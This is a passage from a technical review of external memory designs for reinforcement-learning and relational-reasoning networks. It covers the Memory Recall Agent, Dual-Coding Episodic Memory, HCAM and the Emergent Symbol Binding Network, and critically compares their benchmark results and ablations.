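The "interpolation" label doesn't fit the first row, where all training episodes had 50 trials and the test episodes were shorter. Fortunato and colleagues list the delays in the second and third rows in seconds, but that can't be right for Change Detection. An episode lasts at most 300 seconds, so a 130-second delay would leave time for only two rounds, yet people earned about 47 points.

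A larger weakness of the design is that both tests change the scale and the stimuli together. No test used new stimuli at a scale from training, so when an agent does badly, the result doesn't show whether the new scale or the new stimuli caused the problem.

### What the memory added

Fortunato and colleagues compared versions of the agent with and without each component, training each version three times. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play. A feedforward controller carries nothing from one step to the next, so it has no memory without the external one.

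| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward controller | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| Feedforward controller + memory | 42.3 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| LSTM + predictive loss | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| LSTM + memory | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| LSTM + memory + reconstruction loss | 82.2 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| LSTM + memory + predictive loss (Memory Recall Agent) | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

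Adding the memory to the LSTM raised the average score by 5.7 points in training and by 9.8 and 10.2 points in the two holdout tests. The standard errors are between 3 and 7 points, so the averages are not very precise, but the memory helped in training and in both holdout tests with both controllers. It raised scores on nine tasks in training and on six in each holdout test.

A few tasks account for most of the benefit in the holdout tests. In the longer version of Visuomotor Mapping, the LSTM scored 32.3 out of 75 without the memory and 72.3 with it. In Continuous Recognition, the LSTM alone did about as well as guessing, scoring 20.9 out of 40 in the shorter test and 37.3 out of 75 in the longer one. The memory raised these scores to 39.7 and 56.6. Both tasks mainly require the agent to recognise an image it has already seen, and a search for the nearest key does this well.

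NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also made its reviews public. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the results had less to do with generalisation than with the need for memory in different kinds of task. This is largely true of the two image tasks. In Visuomotor Mapping, the LSTM earned 67 percent of the possible points in training and 68 percent in the shorter test, so it had nothing to lose by moving to new images. It simply couldn't remember enough of them. (The longer test is different, since the LSTM's share fell to 43 percent there.)

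Transitive Inference is better evidence of generalisation. In training, the memory made little difference to the LSTM, which scored 8.67 without it and 8.98 with it. The memory helped more on unfamiliar chains, where the score rose from 5.31 to 6.76 with six objects in new colours and from 7.32 to 8.84 with eight objects. Each agent had only three runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

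### Memory and prediction together

On average, the memory and the predictive loss together added more than the sum of their separate gains. In the extrapolation test, the memory alone added 10.2 points, the loss alone 2.1, and both together 17.0. In training, the memory alone added 5.7 points, the loss alone 4.6, and both together 19.9. Fortunato and colleagues found that the joint gain exceeded the sum on seven tasks in training and on six in each holdout test.

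The effect is easiest to see in the basic version of Spot the Difference, where an agent that guesses between the two objects would earn about 0.5. After the longest delay, the LSTM earned 0.46 on its own, 0.45 with the memory, and 0.49 with the predictive loss. With both, it earned 0.78. A likely explanation is that the memory is of little use until the stored states contain the objects' colours, and the stop-gradient prevents later errors from training the agent to store them. The predictive loss may train it to do so instead. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, had argued much the same about an earlier agent, that memory is not enough unless the right information is stored in the right format.

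The predictive loss and the memory are not always both needed. In Change Detection, the predictive loss alone raised the LSTM's extrapolation score from 25.4 to 42.7, and adding the memory raised it only to 43.0. In Visuomotor Mapping, nearly all of the improvement came from the memory.

An agent's auxiliary loss could also matter more than whether it had a memory. In one navigation task, where the goal is visible among buildings, the LSTM with the memory and the predictive loss earned 12.7 points in the mid-sized arena and 3.4 in the largest, little better than the plain LSTM's 11.4 and 2.7. With the reconstruction loss instead, it earned 25.2 and 12.5, close to the human scores of 23.5 and 14.3. The two versions had been closer in training, at 32.5 and 36.0.

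### Where the agents failed

On What Then Where, the plain LSTM did better than every other version. It earned 37.2 of 50 points in training, compared with 26.2 after adding the memory and 24.2 for the full Memory Recall Agent. Its lead shrank in the holdout tests, where it scored 25.1 and 17.5, against 23.1 and 15.5 for the full agent. With the reconstruction loss added, an LSTM with memory earned only 3.0 points in training, far below the roughly 12.5 expected from choosing among the four digits at random.

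One possible reason is that each episode contains many rounds and training used only five different digits. The buffer therefore fills with entries from earlier rounds in which the same digits appeared in other places, and the nearest keys may come from the wrong round. An LSTM can overwrite the old digit when a new round begins, whereas the buffer keeps old entries until it runs out of space.

A recent benchmark gives this explanation some support, although it didn't include the Memory Recall Agent. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) built a maze of connected corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor replaces the previous one and tells the agent which way to turn at the end. With ten corridors of random length, up to 10 steps each, an LSTM succeeded every time, two agents with more structured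 memories never succeeded, and a transformer succeeded 1 percent of the time. The transformer's result is weaker evidence because the transformer also failed with a single corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's better results to its learned gates, since a recurrent network without gates did worse. But all the agents, including the LSTM, scored zero at keeping track of several coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions.

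Scores dropped most sharply from training to testing on the navigation tasks. In the arena with buildings and an invisible goal, the Memory Recall Agent scored 30.5 in training, well above the human score of 17.4. It scored only 2.4 in the mid-sized test and 1.1 in the largest, where people scored 12.4 and 4.9. In the empty arena, its score fell from 13.0 in training to 0.23 in the mid-sized test and 0.07 in the largest, close to random play.

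During training in the arena with buildings, the agent reached the goal faster on each return, so it had learned to use its memory of the place. However, the holdout tests put the goal in parts of the arena where it had never appeared during training. An agent that has learned to search only the familiar parts may never find the goal, and then its memory holds nothing useful to retrieve.

Other tasks were hard even in training. In the moving-object version of Spot the Difference, no agent scored above 0.47, while people scored 1.0. With several objects in each room, the Memory Recall Agent reached 0.69 in training but only 0.27 and 0.10 in the tests. Fortunato and colleagues conclude that none of their models fully generalised on the harder tasks. They did little tuning and suggest that more might help on the moving-object task.

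### One column or two

The comparison between an LSTM with and without the memory is better controlled than any in the NEC experiments. Both agents had the same convolutional network, LSTM and training method, so the difference in their scores comes from the external memory. But the memory combines room for over a thousand past states, search by similarity, and separate keys and values, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

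Fortunato and colleagues didn't test a one-column version, which would store only the LSTM state in each slot. It might do worse, because the LSTM state also has to drive the agent's actions. It would also lack the image embedding in each key, which should help the agent recognise pictures. The test without jumpy backpropagation is about whether the keys need training, not whether they need a separate column.

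Other work suggests that a memory can work well without separate keys. The LSTM of Ke and colleagues stores a single vector per slot, which it uses both for matching and as the output, and it transferred to longer sequences significantly better than an ordinary LSTM. Wayne and colleagues built two agents whose memories have no separate keys. RL-MEM learned what to store from reward alone, while MERLIN learned mainly by predicting what it would observe. In a memory game where the agent flips one card at a time and scores when two cards in a row match, MERLIN found an optimal strategy and RL-MEM failed.

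## Dual-Coding Episodic Memory: words as keys, images as values

Dual-Coding Episodic Memory stores embeddings of text as keys and embeddings of images as values. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* for an agent that has to learn an object's name from a single encounter. The Memory Recall Agent computes each key from the vectors in the same slot, so its keys and values overlap in content. In Dual-Coding Episodic Memory, a key and its value come from different inputs and are paired only because the agent received them at the same moment. The agent with this memory learned its task almost perfectly, but so did a transformer without an external memory.

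### Paivio's two codes

The design takes its name from dual-coding theory, which the psychologist Allan Paivio developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Paivio, people store knowledge both in words and in mental images, using separate but connected systems. This would explain why the word "truck" is easier to remember than "truth", since only a truck is easy to picture. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), which gives this example, adds that people who studied mixed lists of pictures and words recalled twice as many pictures as words.

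Hill and colleagues borrow the narrower idea of using one code to find the other. Their memory uses words to look up images. They note that an agent that has to speak might need to look up words from images, and that a single memory could do both.

### Storing and reading

At each step, a convolutional network turns the screen into an embedding $v_t$ of 256 numbers, and a language encoder turns the current text into an embedding $\ell_t$ of 32 numbers. The agent writes both to a new slot, with $\ell_t$ as the key and $v_t$ as the value.

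To read, the agent computes a query from the current image, the current text and the previous state of its LSTM. The memory compares the query with all keys by cosine similarity and selects the $k$ best matches. It scales their similarities into weights $\hat{s}_j$ that sum to one and multiplies each value by its weight. The weighted values then pass through a self-attention layer, and the memory adds up the results:

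$$m_j = \hat{s}_j v_j, \qquad r_t = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{SelfAttention}(m_1, \dots, m_k)_j$$

In self-attention, each vector in a set acts as a query over the whole set. Suppose the memory returns two views of a vase, with similarities of 0.9 each, and one view of a cup, with 0.3. Dividing each similarity by the total gives weights of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. A plain weighted sum would blend the three images, whereas the self-attention layer can first adjust each view according to the others.

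The agent reads with three different queries at every step. The results go to the LSTM together with the new image and text.

### "This is a dax"

Each episode takes place in a simulated room with three objects, drawn from a set of 30 household items and toys. In the first phase, the agent has to look at each object in turn. When it looks at the vase, for example, the text "This is a dax" appears, and when it looks at the cup, "This is a blicket". After the third name, or after 30 seconds, the environment moves the objects and the agent to new random positions and gives an instruction, such as "Pick up a dax".

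The query for this instruction should match the key that the agent stored with "This is a dax". The read then returns the image of the vase that the agent saw earlier. The vase's earlier position no longer matters, so the agent has to find an object that looks like the retrieved image, walk to it and hold it more than 25 centimetres above the floor for three steps to earn a reward of 1. Lifting a wrong object ends the episode without this reward. In the standard version, the agent also earns 0.1 for each object it visits in the first phase.

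The environment assigns the names afresh in every episode, so the vase may be a blicket the next time. Slow weights can therefore learn the procedure but not the names. When the names stayed the same in every episode, an ordinary LSTM agent learned to follow the instructions. Children are good at linking a new word to an unfamiliar object after one exposure, an ability psychologists call fast-mapping.

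### Four agents after a billion steps

Hill and colleagues trained four kinds of agent five times each, with and without a reconstruction loss for the current image and text. The table gives the average share of correct choices, with standard deviations where the loss was used. Choosing an object at random gives 0.33.

| Agent | Steps in memory | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
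| LSTM | No external memory | 0.33 | 0.61 (0.27) |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 1,024 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Transformer-XL | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.98 (0.01) |
| Dual-Coding Episodic Memory | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.98 (0.01) |
| Transformer-XL | 100 | – | 0.73 (0.35) |
| Dual-Coding Episodic Memory | 100 | – | 0.98 (0.01) |

Without the reconstruction loss, no agent did better than guessing. Like the Memory Recall Agent's memory, which relied on a predictive loss, the memory was of little use until a training signal other than reward taught the network to represent its observations.

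The Differentiable Neural Computer comes close to the one-column control that the earlier experiments lacked. Each slot in this version holds one vector, a learned mixture of image, text and the agent's internal state, which is used both for matching and as the output. The agent had the same kind of encoders, the same number of slots and the same similarity measure as the dual-coding agent, but did much worse. It also had no self-attention layer after the read, and its LSTM received each read one step later, so any of these differences could have contributed to the worse result.

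A cleaner control would store the text and image embeddings side by side in one column and leave the rest of the dual-coding agent unchanged. This control would probably share the Neural Turing Machine's problem with cosine similarity, which compares the query with the whole row. The text would take up only 32 of the 288 numbers in each row, so if all the numbers are of similar size, a query that matches the text exactly and has zeros for the image would have a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the right row.

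The transformer's success shows that the designer does not have to build in the split between words and images. At each step, the transformer receives the word and image embeddings joined into one vector. Hill and colleagues point out that its attention can learn to take queries and keys from the text and values from the image, but they don't report whether it did. The dual-coding agent learned slightly faster than the transformer, which they thought unsurprising because it was designed with this task in mind.

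Of the four agents, only the two that reliably solved the task keep keys separate from values. This fits the idea that the separation helps, but a four-layer transformer also differs from an LSTM in many other ways.

### Making do with fewer slots

A well-trained agent needs 80 to 120 steps to finish an episode, so with a memory of 100 steps it may lose the first name before the instruction arrives. Under this limit, the dual-coding agent still scored 0.98, while Transformer-XL fell to 0.73. Transformer-XL's large standard deviation is roughly what three runs that solved the task and two that stayed at chance would produce. The shorter memory may therefore have made training unreliable rather than made the trained agent weak.

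Hill and colleagues conclude that external memories use their slots more efficiently. However, the dual-coding agent also has an LSTM, which can carry information forward after the memory has dropped it, whereas the transformer must pass old information from one window of steps to the next. The dual-coding agent learned efficiently even with 50 slots, and Hill and colleagues infer that the LSTM retained what the memory lost. The comparison therefore favours combining an external memory with an LSTM, but does not show that storing words separately from images caused the advantage.

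Both agents failed with 20 slots, but the dual-coding agent succeeded after Hill and colleagues added a rule for selective writing. Under this rule, the agent stores only the step on which the text changes and the two steps after it. Three naming sentences then take up nine slots, and the many steps on which the agent only walks around take up none. With this rule, the agent learned about as efficiently with 20 slots as the transformer did with 1,024.

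The rule works because new text is rare in this task and nearly always important, while the image changes constantly. In a room with a radio playing, the memory would fill up with irrelevant sentences. A one-column memory could also use the rule.

### Unfamiliar objects and larger groups

Hill and colleagues then froze the trained agent's weights and tested it under new conditions. Choosing at random among three objects would again succeed a third of the time, except in the test of how many objects the agent could handle.

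An agent trained with three objects per episode was right about 70 percent of the time when tested with five objects and about 50 percent with eight. Random guessing would give 20 and 12.5 percent. Training with more objects per episode reduced the drop. The memory has 1,024 slots, more than enough for eight names, so the drop probably comes from how the agent searches the room or uses what it retrieves.

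The agent also encountered ten objects it had never seen in training. It handled them almost perfectly after training on 20 other objects, but did much worse after training on only three (a boat, a book and a bottle), probably because its encoder had only had to tell those three apart.

One test measured whether the agent could extend a new name to other members of a category. After learning a name for one chair, for instance, it had to pick up a different chair. The objects came from ShapeNet, a large library of three-dimensional models, and belonged to categories missing from training. The agent succeeded about 55 percent of the time, and 88 percent when its training had also required it to extend names in this way.

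During the first phase, the agent stores many views of each object as it moves. Agents that retrieved only the best match did worse than agents that retrieved several entries at once, both in training and on new objects and new categories. One view of a mug may hide its handle, so comparing several views should give the agent a better idea of what to look for.

The agent could also combine new words with old ones. It learned what "put", "bed" and "box" mean through ordinary training, and separately learned to lift objects with new names. It then followed instructions such as "Put the dax on the bed" well above chance, though its training had never included putting a newly named object somewhere. When training did include this, it was nearly perfect.

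Hill and colleagues ran almost all these tests on the dual-coding agent alone. The tests show that the agent can generalise, but a transformer trained the same way might have done just as well.

### A second environment

Only one test on new objects included all four agents. It took place in DeepMind Lab, another simulated world. The agent moves down a corridor and bumps into three objects, each of which disappears as its name appears. In the room at the end, it finds two of the objects and has to touch the one named. Random guessing would score 0.5. All agents used the reconstruction loss, and Hill and colleagues did not tune them for the new environment. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs.

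| Agent | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.40 (0.06) |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 0.48 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.15) |
| Transformer-XL, 100 steps | 0.70 (0.28) | 0.55 (0.29) |
| Dual-Coding Episodic Memory, 100 slots | 0.80 (0.26) | 0.65 (0.32) |

The dual-coding agent has the highest averages, but its lead over the transformer is only about what one more successful run would produce. Its training score is consistent with three runs mastering the task and two staying at chance, and the transformer's with two mastering it and three staying at chance. (The paper's text instead gives the transformer three successful runs and the dual-coding agent two.) The results vary too much for five runs to show which of the two is better. Both did better on average than the LSTM and the Differentiable Neural Computer, as in the first environment.

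### Rewarding the agent for new words

The reward of 0.1 for visiting each object matters a great deal. Without it, an untrained agent gets nothing for finding out names and only rarely lifts the right object by luck. Hill and colleagues replaced this reward with a bonus for novelty, adapted from a method called Never Give Up. The bonus is high when a new embedding $e$ is far from its ten nearest neighbours $e_i$ in memory:

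$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert e - e_i \rVert^2}{\bar{\rho} + c}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\epsilon}{\max(\rho_i - \rho_{\min}, 0) + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i \kappa_i} + c}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is a running average of distances, and $c$, $\epsilon$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are small constants. If the denominator of $r$ reaches 2, the bonus is zero.

If the agent reads a new sentence whose embedding is at an average distance from everything stored, each $\rho_i$ is about 1 and, with the paper's constants, $r$ is about 30. Once the memory holds one copy of the sentence, $r$ drops to about 1, and after four copies it is zero. The agent therefore gains little by looking at the same object for longer and has a reason to look for the next name.

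Because the memory has separate columns for text and images, the agent can compute a bonus for each and weight them differently. Hill and colleagues multiplied the text bonus by 0.001 and the image bonus by 0.00003, so the agent earned about 0.03 for a new sentence and about 0.001 for an equally novel image. With these bonuses, the dual-coding agent solved the task without a reward for visiting objects. The Differentiable Neural Computer did not solve it, presumably because a new sentence changes its mixed vectors too little to stand out from the constant changes in the image.

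This advantage comes from keeping text and images separate, not from using one to look up the other. An agent could compute the same bonuses from two plain lists of past embeddings, one for text and one for images.

Later work on exploration used language without this kind of memory. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022), Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured novelty with embeddings from models trained on captioned images, and their agents did better in simulated 3D worlds. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), methods that used language beat versions without it by 47 to 85 percent across 13 tasks.

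### Remembering whole stretches of time

Hill's group soon moved on to other memories. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), among them Hill, presented Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) in *Towards mental time travel*. It divides the past into chunks, which were 16 steps long in the word-learning tasks. The key for each chunk is the average of its vectors, and the value is the whole sequence. To read, the agent first compares a query with the keys, then applies ordinary attention within the best-matching chunks. If $x$ is the current input, $S_i$ the average of chunk $i$ and $C_i$ its full content, the result is

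$$R_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(Q(x) \cdot S_i\right), \qquad r = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} R_i \,\text{Attention}(x, C_i)$$

where $Q$ is a learned projection. HCAM has keys and values, but both contain words and images together.

Lampinen and colleagues made the naming task harder by inserting other short tasks between the names and the instruction. They trained agents with up to two of these distractions and tested them with ten. They also strung several episodes together and asked about a word from the first. The table gives the percentage of final choices that were correct. Guessing would score about 33%.

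| Test | HCAM | Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten distractions | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 |
| Word from the first of four episodes | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 |
| Word from the first of two episodes, with five distractions in each | 71.1 | 48.7 | 22.9 |

The LSTM agent often ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. HCAM and Transformer-XL had learned the training tasks equally well and differed only when they had to remember for longer. Doubling the transformer's width or depth didn't make up the difference. Restricting its attention to the most relevant single steps kept it from learning the naming task properly, so the benefit doesn't come from selective reading alone. HCAM's advantage more likely comes from storing and retrieving whole stretches of time than from having separate keys and values, which Transformer-XL also has.

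These naming tests did not include Dual-Coding Episodic Memory, and Lampinen and colleagues say the earlier work used "transformer-based agents". They still kept the reconstruction loss and again found it necessary.

### Fast-mapping without a separate memory

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), again including Hill, tested fast-mapping with a language model in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only an encoder that turns images into embeddings the model can process like words. They then gave it a few images labelled "dax" or "blicket" and asked it to name another. The model could link names to images only through attention over this context. With two names and five examples of each, it was right 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With five names, it was no better than chance.

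Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) included the two-name version in *VL-ICL Bench*, a set of tests for models that handle images and text. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on this test GPT-4.1 named every image correctly after two examples per category, and that an open model with 30 billion parameters reached 98.5 percent after four. The paper describes the test as having five names rather than two, so its figures may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. These models also have an easier job than Hill and colleagues' agent, which had to find the objects and act on what it learned. But as long as the examples fit into a model's context, linking new words to images no longer seems to need a special memory.

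Paivio's theory has also inspired a memory for agents whose experience doesn't fit in their context. In *DMV-Bench*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2026) had agents browse a simulated furniture shop over several sessions and then return to a product whose picture contained, say, a red baseball cap that no text in the shop mentioned. The paper's memory, DualMem, stores an image embedding and a caption embedding for each product. It compares the request with both, ranks products by a weighted sum of the two similarities, and gives the agent the pictures and captions of the top five.

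The agent found the right product 82.0 percent of the time when the search put three quarters of the weight on images and the rest on captions, compared with 79.7 percent with images alone and 65.1 percent with captions alone. The test was bound to favor images because it kept the clue out of the shop's text. The 2.3 points gained by adding captions could be chance, since the comparison used only 793 requests.

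Unlike Hill and colleagues' memory, DualMem can find an image directly from a sentence, because it uses an encoder trained to give matching texts and images similar embeddings. The image embedding itself serves as a key, so the search doesn't require a stored word. This works for "red baseball cap", but not for a word like "dax", which has no meaning until someone uses it to name an object.

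## The Emergent Symbol Binding Network: a controller that sees only keys

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) stores image embeddings as values, like Dual-Coding Episodic Memory, but its controller generates the keys and never receives an image. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, 2020) designed it to learn abstract rules, such as "the third item repeats the first", from a few examples and apply them to unfamiliar images. After training on only two or five characters, it applied such rules to new characters with at least 95 percent accuracy, while none of six other networks exceeded about 80 percent. But the ESBN also relied on a special way of normalising the images, and the other networks received the images directly, so the two-column memory doesn't account for the whole difference.

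### Indirection

The design relies on indirection, which means binding two representations together and then using one to retrieve the other. A spreadsheet formula that adds cells A1 and B1 works for any numbers, because it refers to them only by their addresses. Webb and colleagues wanted a controller that handles images in the same way, so that a rule learned with some images would work with any others.

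They therefore split the network into two streams that interact only through the memory. In one, an encoder turns each image into an embedding of 128 numbers. In the other, an LSTM controller works with keys of 256 numbers, which it produces itself.

The network processes a problem one image at a time. At step $t$, the controller takes its previous state and whatever the memory returned at the previous step, and outputs a new key $k_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, the encoder produces the embedding $z_t$, and the memory compares it with the embeddings of all earlier images:

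$$s_i = z_i \cdot z_t, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j<t} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad c_i = \text{sigmoid}(\gamma s_i + \beta)$$

$$r_t = g_t \sum_{i<t} w_i\, [k_i, c_i]$$

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The square brackets append the confidence value $c_i$ to the key. The controller receives a mixture of earlier keys, plus one number for how well the new image matched. The network then adds $k_t$ and $z_t$ to the memory as a new row, without ever overwriting an old one. After the last image, the controller gets one extra step before it answers.

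The ESBN reverses the usual key-to-value lookup. The memory compares the query, an image embedding, with the stored values and returns keys. By the usual definitions, the names of the two columns are swapped. The read is like searching a spreadsheet for a number and getting back the address of the cell that contains it.

The names fit better in an earlier version of the network, which Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) described in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*. That version searched the memory in both directions. A new image retrieved keys, and the controller could also emit a query, match it against the keys and retrieve image embeddings. A decoder then generated the predicted next image from those embeddings.

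### Four rules and a hundred characters

Webb and colleagues tested the network on four tasks, all made from the same 100 Unicode characters, each drawn as a small grey-scale image.

In the same/different task, the network receives two characters and has to decide whether they are identical. In relational match-to-sample, it receives a source pair and two target pairs, and has to choose the target pair whose characters are related in the same way as the source pair's. If the source pair is AA and the target pairs are BC and DD, the answer is DD, because AA and DD each repeat one character. If the source pair were AE, the answer would be BC.

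The distribution-of-three task is a simplified version of a problem from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. The first row shows three characters, and the second shows two of them in any order. The network has to pick the missing one from four options.

The identity rules task is based on an experiment with seven-month-old infants by Gary Marcus and colleagues. The infants learned the pattern in sequences such as "ga ni ga" and "li na li" and recognised it in new syllables. In the visual version, the first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network has to complete a second row of different characters with the same pattern, again choosing from four options.

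For each task, Webb and colleagues withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of the 100 characters from training. When they withheld any, they tested only on those. In the same/different task, they also withheld 98, which left four training problems, made by pairing each of the two remaining characters with itself and with the other in either order. In the other tasks, withholding 95 characters left enough for 480 training problems in relational match-to-sample, 360 in distribution-of-three and 8,640 in identity rules. Most conditions with fewer characters withheld used 10,000.

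### Temporal context normalisation

Before the embeddings reach the memory, the ESBN rescales them with a method called temporal context normalisation. It adjusts each number in an embedding according to its average and spread over the images in the same problem. If $z_{tk}$ is feature $k$ of image $t$, and the problem has $T$ images, then

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{tk}, \qquad d_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_{tk}-\mu_k)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat{z}_{tk} = a\,\frac{z_{tk}-\mu_k}{d_k} + b$$

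Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. If a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 in three images, the normalised values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The values 20, 40 and 60 give the same result, because the method keeps the relations between the images and discards the absolute size of the numbers.

Webb, Dulberg and colleagues had introduced the method for an LSTM without an external memory in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020). They trained the network on analogies between squares of different size, brightness and position, using only small, dim squares in the upper left of the image, then tested it on squares increasingly far outside this range. Each problem had seven options, so guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. The normalised network scored 77.0 percent in the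 nearest test and 61.6 percent in the furthest, while a network without normalisation scored 23.9 and 16.7 percent. Batch normalisation, which averages over different problems rather than over the images in one problem, gave 29.0 and 30.8 percent.

The normalisation window has to fit the task, so the designer has to know where each problem begins and ends. When the researchers normalised over five images at a time, which mixed images from different four-image analogies, accuracy fell to 41.5 and 31.6 percent.

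### Same or different, worked by hand

When the second character arrives in the same/different task, the memory contains a single entry. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so the memory returns the first key whether or not the characters match. The controller can detect a match only from the confidence value.

Normalisation makes this easy. If the two characters are identical, every feature equals its average, so all the normalised features are 0 and so is their dot product. Each feature that differs between the characters becomes 1 for one image and −1 for the other, which adds −1 to the dot product, so 50 differing features give a dot product of −50. At the starting values of $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence value is 0.5 for identical characters and practically 0 for different ones.

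This holds before any training and for almost any pair of characters. The controller only has to learn which of the two numbers means "same", so it is less surprising that four problems, repeated 100 times, were enough. The other networks receive the full pattern of ones and minus ones, which changes from pair to pair, and have to learn that the pattern doesn't matter.

Webb and colleagues confirmed the role of the confidence value by removing it. Accuracy fell to 50 percent on the same/different task but did not change on distribution-of-three and identity rules, which require only the best match. Suppose the first row of a distribution-of-three problem is ABC, the second row begins with C and A, and the options are A, B, C and D. B has appeared once in the rows, so as an option it retrieves the key from step 2 alone. A and C have each appeared twice, so each retrieves an even mixture of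 two keys. The controller can use this difference to pick B without knowing how close any match was.

In relational match-to-sample, the network learned much more slowly without the confidence value but ended up just as accurate, at 96.0 percent with five training characters. Once the memory contains several entries, a character that matches none of them tends to retrieve a blend of keys, which the controller can learn to recognise as a sign that the character is new.

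The same effect can replace the confidence value. Webb and colleagues built a version whose memory starts with one learned entry, initially all zeros, and it solved the same/different task perfectly in every condition. In the example above, identical characters give both entries a score of 0, so each gets half the weight. With different characters, the first image scores −50, and the starting entry gets nearly all the weight. The network thus needs some measure of how good a match is, but that measure doesn't have to be a separate confidence value.

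### Results with the fewest training characters

The six comparison networks used the same type of encoder as the ESBN. They included an LSTM and a one-layer transformer. Two others had external memories. The Neural Turing Machine had ten memory slots, and Metalearned Neural Memory stores information by rewriting the weights of a small network. The Relation Net feeds every pair of embeddings through the same network and adds up the results, and PrediNet uses attention to pick out pairs of objects and computes the differences between them. The table gives each network's average accuracy, in percent, over ten training runs in the hardest condition of each task. All the networks used temporal context normalisation except in the second-to-last row.

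| Network | Same/different (2 training characters) | Relational match-to-sample (5) | Distribution-of-three (5) | Identity rules (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Relation Net | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
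| PrediNet | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| ESBN without normalisation | 50.1 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 95.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The gap was much smaller with 15 training characters. All seven networks then scored above 94 percent on same/different and relational match-to-sample. On the other two tasks, the ESBN scored over 99 percent and five of its rivals between 89 and 95. (The Relation Net did worse, probably because it compares items in pairs and these tasks involve sets of three. It improved greatly with ten times as many training problems.)

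The rivals seem to have been limited more by the variety of characters in their training than by the number of problems. In the identity rules task, cutting the training characters from 15 to five reduced the number of training problems only slightly, from 10,000 to 8,640, but the average accuracy of the same five rivals fell from about 92 to about 63 percent. They had apparently learned the rule partly in terms of particular characters, and five characters were too few for what they learned to carry over to new ones.

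The Neural Turing Machine clearly outperformed the plain LSTM only on relational match-to-sample, so an external memory alone brought little benefit on the other tasks. Webb and colleagues accept that a Neural Turing Machine can in principle learn to bind variables, as role-filler experiments with many more training items had suggested. But they conclude that in practice it doesn't when training is this limited.

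The ESBN also learned faster than the other networks. It reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 updates on every task. The others learned the same/different task within a few hundred updates but needed thousands or tens of thousands for the rest. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) compares the ESBN's four training examples with the fewer than 20 that young children typically need for relational tasks, although children, unlike the ESBN, don't see each example 100 times.

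### How much the normalisation contributed

Nearly every network did better with temporal context normalisation than without it. With five training characters, it raised the transformer's accuracy on relational match-to-sample from 49.9 to 79.8 percent and the Neural Turing Machine's accuracy on identity rules from 25.0 to 64.9 percent. The one clear exception was PrediNet on the same/different task.

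The ESBN needed normalisation most on the two tasks that depend on how good a match is. Without it, the ESBN never did better than chance on same/different, even when no characters were withheld, whereas the transformer was right every time in that condition. The cause may be the confidence value. The encoder's last layer outputs no negative numbers, so the dot product of two raw embeddings is never negative. If that product is large for both matching and different characters, the sigmoid gives nearly 1 in both cases. Webb and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped.

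On the other two tasks, the memory design helped in a way that normalisation can't explain. Without normalisation, the ESBN scored 62.0 percent on distribution-of-three and 95.2 percent on identity rules. Even with normalisation, no rival scored above 34.8 percent on the first or 67.1 percent on the second.

In relational match-to-sample, Webb and colleagues normalised each pair separately. This turns both members of an identical pair into zeros and the members of a different pair into opposites, so the normalisation already makes the comparison the task is about. Every network had this help, so the ranking is still fair, but the high scores are partly due to the researchers' knowledge of the task.

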